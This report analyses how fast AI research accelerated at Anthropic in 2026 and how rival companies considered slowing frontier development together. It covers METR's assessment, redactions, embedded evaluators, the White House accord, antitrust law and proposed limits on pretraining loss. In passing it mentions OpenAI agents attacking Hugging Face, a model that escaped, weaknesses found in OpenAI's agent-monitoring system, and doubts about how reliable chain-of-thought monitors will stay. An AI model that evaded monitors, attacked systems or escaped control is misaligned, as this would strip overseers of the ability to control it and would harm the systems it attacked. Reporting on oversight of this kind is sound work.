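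METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore depended on Anthropic's records and staff interviews.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

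Including unreleased models affected this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were included. Someone looking only at released models could have argued that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its usual pace. The internal models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. METR could place them on the same timeline because it knew when each one had become available to most of Anthropic's staff.

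The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the analysts' choices, which matter at least as much. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

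After also considering evidence beyond the benchmarks, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

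METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

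In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the staff's figure may be consistent with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted material.

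Better models come from both more computing power and better methods. If each normally makes training three times as effective every year, together they make it nine times as effective. Doubling the pace would then mean making it 81 times as effective in a year. If computing power still contributes only a factor of three, better methods have to contribute a factor of 27, which would normally take three years.

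Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power does not grow any faster, then finding better methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the earlier steps, Cotra estimates that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by between four and nine. The figure may now be closer to ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A threshold therefore has to specify whether it measures labour, methods or overall progress, since a company could truthfully describe the same year as a 10-fold, 3-fold or 2-fold acceleration, respectively.

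### What Anthropic redacted

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic left METR's main conclusions in place.

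METR published a table describing what it had seen but could not discuss. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

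Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but said that publishing the details would hurt the company commercially and might speed up its rivals. The concern is reasonable, especially for anyone who thinks the race is already too fast. But the best evidence of how quickly a company is improving its models will often be useful to its rivals too, so the same argument could justify withholding almost anything important.

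METR published its assessment two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, even though it contradicted the impression Anthropic had given in August. That gives readers some reason to trust METR. However, investors may have been pleased to learn that Anthropic was improving its models so quickly. The report therefore does not show how Anthropic would respond to a finding that could seriously hurt its business, such as evidence that it had released a model without the safeguards it promised.

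Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. A similar check at OpenAI could have settled whether its superalignment team got the computing power it was promised.

METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to soften its criticism.

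Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the full evidence without handing it to rival companies, provided they kept it confidential.

### How a small difference can decide whether a promise applies

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Progress must double to meet the AI research threshold in Anthropic's policy, and the company's two remaining promises to delay a model apply only at around that level.

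The private version of the August report was less definite. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators showed a 1.97-fold acceleration in progress. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly two than as less than two.

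Alongside its main assessment, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. The AP story by Chan and Huamani quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

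Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell a 1.97-fold acceleration from a doubling. In the example where doubling the pace of progress makes training 81 times as effective, a 1.97-fold acceleration would make it about 76 times as effective. The estimates in the table vary by more than this difference.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with earlier progress | Has progress doubled? |
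|---|---|---|
| One leading indicator from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 | Just short |
| Benchmark scores before the latest internal models | About 1.7 | No |
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Just short, but it may have |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | Depends on the assumptions |
| Benchmark scores including other developers' models | 1.4 | No |
| METR's overall judgement for October | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | Borderline |

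The answer also depends on how someone reads the threshold. Cotra takes it to mean that overall progress must double and that AI must plausibly be the reason. On that reading, the METR report suggests Anthropic has already crossed it. A stricter reader might require AI alone to double the pace. If AI caused 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it would have raised the pace only about 1.7-fold. At that same share, overall progress would have to reach 2.25 times its old speed for AI alone to have doubled it.

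The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. According to Cotra, the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline but warned that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow then. If the proper baseline were only 10 percent faster, an acceleration of 1.97 would fall to about 1.8.

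Anthropic decides which of these readings to use. Cotra reports that, in the week METR published its assessment, the company told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its August wording to avoid a promise, and it had an honest reason to say "not yet", because it privately thought the estimate was probably too high. But a reader of the public report would have thought the company was further from the threshold than its own estimate suggested.

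Crossing Anthropic's AI research threshold would not automatically have led to a delay, because its promises to delay also depend on whether it has a clear lead or whether all its competitors are careful. Even so, a better-designed threshold would deal with uncertainty explicitly. OpenAI tightened its security for Astra because it could not rule out a Critical rating. If Anthropic had applied the same rule to its AI research threshold, an estimate of 1.97 would have triggered it.

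Companies could also agree on a measure that is harder to dispute, such as pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, nearly employee-level access to a company's offices, systems and staff. On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host a team of them. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any agreement to slow down, and said Anthropic would do it regardless of what other companies did.

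OpenAI's position was less specific. Chan and Huamani report that Altman supported the idea of independent evaluators with employee-like access. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, the company also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Supporting a bill commits a company to little unless the bill passes, but OpenAI's support suggests it was willing to accept a rule it could not later rewrite.

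On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR staff this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them moved into Anthropic's offices, where they had company equipment and could use its internal tools. Anthropic also said it was working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

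OpenAI has also let evaluators examine its safeguards. In a three-week exercise inside the company, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, as it stood on and before 21 July 2026. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting systems in use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified this. A team embedded in the company could verify such patches.

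METR does not charge companies for its assessments and relies on donations, although developers give it free access to their models. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This is stricter than in financial auditing, where companies pay their own auditors. But relying on donations limits how many experts an evaluator can hire, and frontier developers can pay the same people far more.

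METR has gained more control over what it publishes, though Anthropic still has some say. In September, Anthropic could edit METR's (2026) summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto it, though the company did not change any of its conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot block publication under the new arrangement. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

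| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Could edit the summary, but METR approved the final text |
| Review of the risk report on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
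| Assessment of AI research, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say so |
| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Access close to an employee's | No veto, but can require some redactions |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection about staff numbers is also fair, because the nuclear industry's INPO has sent 18 to 25 experts to its largest inspections of a single plant, while METR has six people at a company that is changing its models every few weeks.

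Very few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked at AI companies or have friends there. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave only evaluators who could not tell when a company was misleading them. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Using several organisations with different staff and funding would reduce reliance on one group's judgement, and Anthropic has started to do this.

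Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, who have a regulator's powers. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR cannot order the company to fix a problem or delay a release. METR's main power is to publish what it finds, or to leave and explain why.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants common measurement standards, a way for evaluators to report failed safety checks to people outside the company, and a requirement that companies fix what evaluators find. Without that requirement, an embedded team could establish that Anthropic had crossed its AI research threshold, but the company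 would still decide how to respond.

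## Whether rival companies can agree to slow down together

If a company halts at one of its own thresholds while its rivals continue, it alone bears the losses from halting. A conditional commitment spreads those losses, because it binds a company only if its rivals are bound too. In the second half of 2026, the leaders of the largest American AI companies began discussing such a commitment for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve so that safety work can keep up.

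### What a joint slowdown needs

Suppose a company is one month ahead of its nearest rival. If it alone delays its next model by six weeks, it ends up two weeks behind. If both companies delay by six weeks, they lose some revenue, but the first company keeps its lead and both gain six weeks for safety work. A company could reasonably refuse to slow down alone and still accept the joint delay, much as the race models predict.

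To agree on a joint delay, companies need a measure that gives comparable results across their models and an agreed limit on it. They also need a way to check on each other, because a company that secretly kept going would gain more once its rivals had slowed down. Finally, they have to decide what happens if a developer that never signed passes the limit. If the agreement then lapses, one careless outsider can end it for everyone. If it stays in force, the signatories are held back while a competitor is not, much like a company that has made a unilateral commitment.

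Another weakness of conditional promises is that companies can all keep them without slowing down. Each can say it would slow down if the others did, and then wait for someone else to go first. It is hard to judge whether the companies are sincere until somebody proposes a specific limit.

### The employees' statement and Amodei's essay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down.

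The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown, and no company promised one, which probably made the statement easier for senior people to sign. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that the companies should start designing such tools themselves before the government got involved.

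Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting even though all would be better off cooperating. OpenAI had just dealt with its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Altman said on a podcast that AI companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against the new capabilities.

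Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body. It could define common tests and employ people to run them, giving companies a shared measure and a way to check compliance. But it would also need the power to set a limit. The chemical industry's common codes achieved little because each company chose its own targets.

On 12 September Amodei, the best-known advocate of a race to the top, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which went further than the employees had. He recalled that Anthropic had always tried to create such a race, but he had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough to manage the risks and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly.

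ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Amodei's plan. Each frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators. The leading companies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, with help from the US and other democratic governments. Those governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

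The heads of three rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but said the details needed to be worked out.

None of these replies named a measure, a limit or a date. Altman came closest to a concrete promise, saying OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. The companies also had a political reason to sound cautious, since the midterm elections were 51 days away and members of Congress were pressing for action. Berkowitz suggests that a public stand on safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not set.

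### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The six were Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

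The accord has four layers, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Each company promises to:

- put "robust internal controls" in place, which include protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems
- monitor those controls itself
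- bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work
- set up a committee of its board to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he planned to appoint a board of about ten people to oversee it. Under the text, the four steps could become law "over time".

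A company could take all four of the accord's steps and still train new models as fast as it can, because the accord neither limits progress nor sets a way to measure it. Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). At the same time, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres. Amodei signed, but told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

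The accord may still be useful. Rivals accepted the same text on the same day, including Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. The audits could also provide some of the checking a later agreement would need. But the chemical industry's experience suggests that outside auditors do little good if they can only confirm that a company follows controls it designed itself.

### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

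Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies can coordinate. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to restrict output is one of the clearest violations, and a joint promise to delay new products could look similar. Customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making almost the same argument.

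Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said OpenAI could address AI safety without new legislation or an antitrust exemption, ABC News reported. He is right about most safety measures. A company can delay a model, give evaluators access or publish data on its own, and rivals may lobby together for a law. Courts are also more tolerant of common safety standards than of limits on output.

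A conditional commitment carries more legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a company that printed newspaper advertising inserts, alleging that it had used a call with investors to invite its only major rival to end a price war. The invitation could be a problem even if the rival never accepted it. A chief executive who publicly offers to delay a model if competitors delay theirs might face a similar accusation, although a court could well treat a safety measure differently from a price rise.

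Critics call an antitrust exemption a ruse because the law does not stop any company from slowing down by itself, and asking for a waiver gives companies an excuse to carry on in the meantime. Companies might also use an exemption to coordinate on matters that have little to do with safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution control to delay the devices it was supposed to develop. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

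A narrow waiver could answer much of this objection. It might cover only a published limit on the most capable models, require officials to attend the companies' meetings, and expire after a year or two. Companies with such a waiver would find it harder to cite the law as a reason for not slowing down.

### Competition with China

Amodei acknowledged in September that if American companies gave up more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. In November he put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A six-week delay would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead, or about 12 percent of a twelve-month one. On these figures, American companies could together slow down by a few months before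 they needed China's cooperation.

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep advancing at the same speed. If they depend heavily on studying American models and methods, slower American progress would slow them down too. If Chinese developers could steal a model's weights, American companies might protect their lead better by pausing to improve security than by racing ahead. But nobody has established how much Chinese progress depends on American progress, and a company that guessed wrong could not easily recover its lead.

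In September, Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change in attitude in China. DeepSeek has since published its policy with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models, so at least one Chinese developer is willing to accept some restraint. However, a company can be more careful about what it releases without slowing development.

Amodei described several possible agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest.

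He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Those treaties were easier to verify than a speed limit would be, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or serving customers.

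### The charge that leading companies want protection

David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic on 12 September to slow down voluntarily, Berkowitz reported. If they refused, Sacks wrote, their talk of pacing would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that would protect them from competitors. In August, Fortune (2026) had already covered his complaint that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers.

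The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge against Amodei's proposal to let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. It compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so expensive that makers of cheap generics can't enter the market. Its particular concern is open models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's paid products.

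Amodei told his critics in August that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. He thought that whether regulation protects large companies or restrains them depends on the rule.

Whether a safety rule favors the leading companies depends on its details. A long and expensive test before every release would be easier for Anthropic to afford than for a start-up. A government power to withdraw models would be particularly hard on developers of open models, who cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. But a limit on the capability of the best models restricts the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up, so it is poorly suited to protecting a leader. It would mainly help a company that expected a rival to overtake it.

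Sacks's challenge is fair in that both companies could slow down without a law. But refusing would not prove they were insincere, because a company can want everyone to slow down while being unwilling to do it alone. Their response to a specific proposal for a joint limit would be better evidence of their sincerity.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text.

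A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in a new passage, it assigns a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. With N tokens in the passage,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A model that always gave the right token a 40 percent chance would have a loss, also called log-perplexity, of about 0.92. At 50 percent, the loss would be about 0.69. A company measures this loss after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and before using reinforcement learning to train the model to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

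Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, even though this would show competitors how far the company had got. The figures cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on part of its own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026, it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

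Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. A limit on loss could therefore hold back dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for, whether people or AI systems did the research. Loss also remains informative after models have mastered the usual benchmarks. It may also be a better guide than computing power, because companies are learning to build more capable models with less computation. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 uses that figure to help decide which developers it covers.

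Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI would have needed about eleven months to cross that range at its pre-2026 rate, but would need less than seven weeks at its recent rate. That leaves little time to study a new ability before the next one appears.

Pachocki therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects these monitors to become less reliable as models improve. His proposal is in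 effect an if-then commitment shared by several companies. He did not say exactly where the first limit should be.

### Problems with comparing and enforcing the limit

Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and about 0.69. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop the second model but not the first. Companies could avoid this by using the same passages and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

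In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent organisation could put together a shared test without much trouble, but they worry more about cheating. A company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its measured loss would be infinite and it would look hopeless at prediction. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might have to read a company's training code and data to catch subtler ones. It may also be unclear whether an unusual training method is a trick.

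Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using. When the limit rises, or somebody breaks it, companies could use these methods to make up most of the lost progress very quickly. Thieves could also take the methods to a developer that had not signed the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research into better pretraining methods as well, although this rule would be much harder to check.

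They still support the proposal, as long as an independent party judges compliance, which Pachocki's version does not require. They argue that the limit gains real time, and that a later burst of progress makes it harmful only if the burst does more damage than the delay prevented. Companies could also improve a weak standard after adopting it.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss data and a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to relying on loss as a limit.

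His first objection is that pretraining loss does not measure any of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The table uses the figures that Faisal reports from Kaplan's article.

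| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in ability despite having nearly the same loss, scoring 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss has at least a certain level of ability, but one with a high loss isn't necessarily weak.

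Kaplan's second objection, like that of Larsen and colleagues, is that companies could cheat. They could change how they train a model so that its loss looked worse without making it less capable, giving up almost nothing.

The third is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. The company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article.

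Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results. He also supports Amodei's proposal that a company wait a set number of days after finishing a powerful new model before using it to develop better AI.

The waiting period would matter more as AI progress sped up. If a company needs 180 days to build each generation of models, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 8 percent longer and a 90-day wait makes it 50 percent longer. If AI cuts the time to 30 days, the 14-day wait makes the cycle 47 percent longer and the 90-day wait quadruples it. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could continue their research with the previous model. To check that a company had followed the rule, an evaluator would need access to its records of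 internal use.

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their articles might suggest. Pachocki had already named advances outside pretraining as a problem and proposed using other measurements as well as loss. Kaplan's examples show that loss alone would be a poor limit, but the measures he would add are harder to estimate precisely. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on its assumptions, so companies could argue for months about whether one of them had crossed a limit. Companies can also estimate a model's loss in advance, but they can measure its final capability only after training it. A workable agreement might use forecasts of loss to decide when a company must stop and ask for a review, and the other measures to decide whether it may continue.

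### What companies have done since September

Companies kept releasing models after their leaders endorsed a slower pace. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm ranked it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both also released that autumn. Musk predicted in November that his company's next major model, Grok 5, would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, the International Business Times UK reported.

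Releases are an imperfect measure of the pace of development, because a company can release many small improvements while holding back its next major model. When Anthropic paused general releases of advanced models on 30 November, it also said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and protection for its model weights, and that no particular incident had led to the delay.

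Anthropic is testing a 14-day waiting period and wants the law to require one of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

| Company | What its leader said on 12 September | Restraint since then | New models since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Companies must improve their models more slowly | Delayed pretraining, paused general releases of advanced models and adopted a 14-day wait | Claude Fable 5.2 |
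| OpenAI | Agreed on the need for pacing | Paused its most powerful training runs after a model escaped, and proposed common limits | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct | No delay announced in response to the essay | Four in seven weeks |
| xAI | "Dario is right" | No delay announced in response to the essay | Grok 5 planned |

By early December the companies had not adopted a common limit. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wants its rivals to slow down too, but Anthropic did not make its own delay conditional on theirs. This unconditional delay partly meets Sacks's challenge. It is also the kind of unilateral restraint that Kaplan had seen little sense in nine months earlier.

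The delay may not have weakened Anthropic's position much. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but a company a few months ahead can wait six weeks and still be in front. Delaying pretraining also leaves Anthropic free to improve its existing models through reinforcement learning, which can produce large gains according to Kaplan's own figures. The transfer of staff limits this somewhat, since some of them had worked on reinforcement learning.

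OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange of data is a small but clear example of one company following another. OpenAI published figures that frontier developers normally keep secret. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thanking the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Twelve days after OpenAI's release, Anthropic published its own curve, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". No law required either company to publish. Publishing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, but rivals that can see each other's progress can more easily agree on a limit and notice when somebody breaks it.
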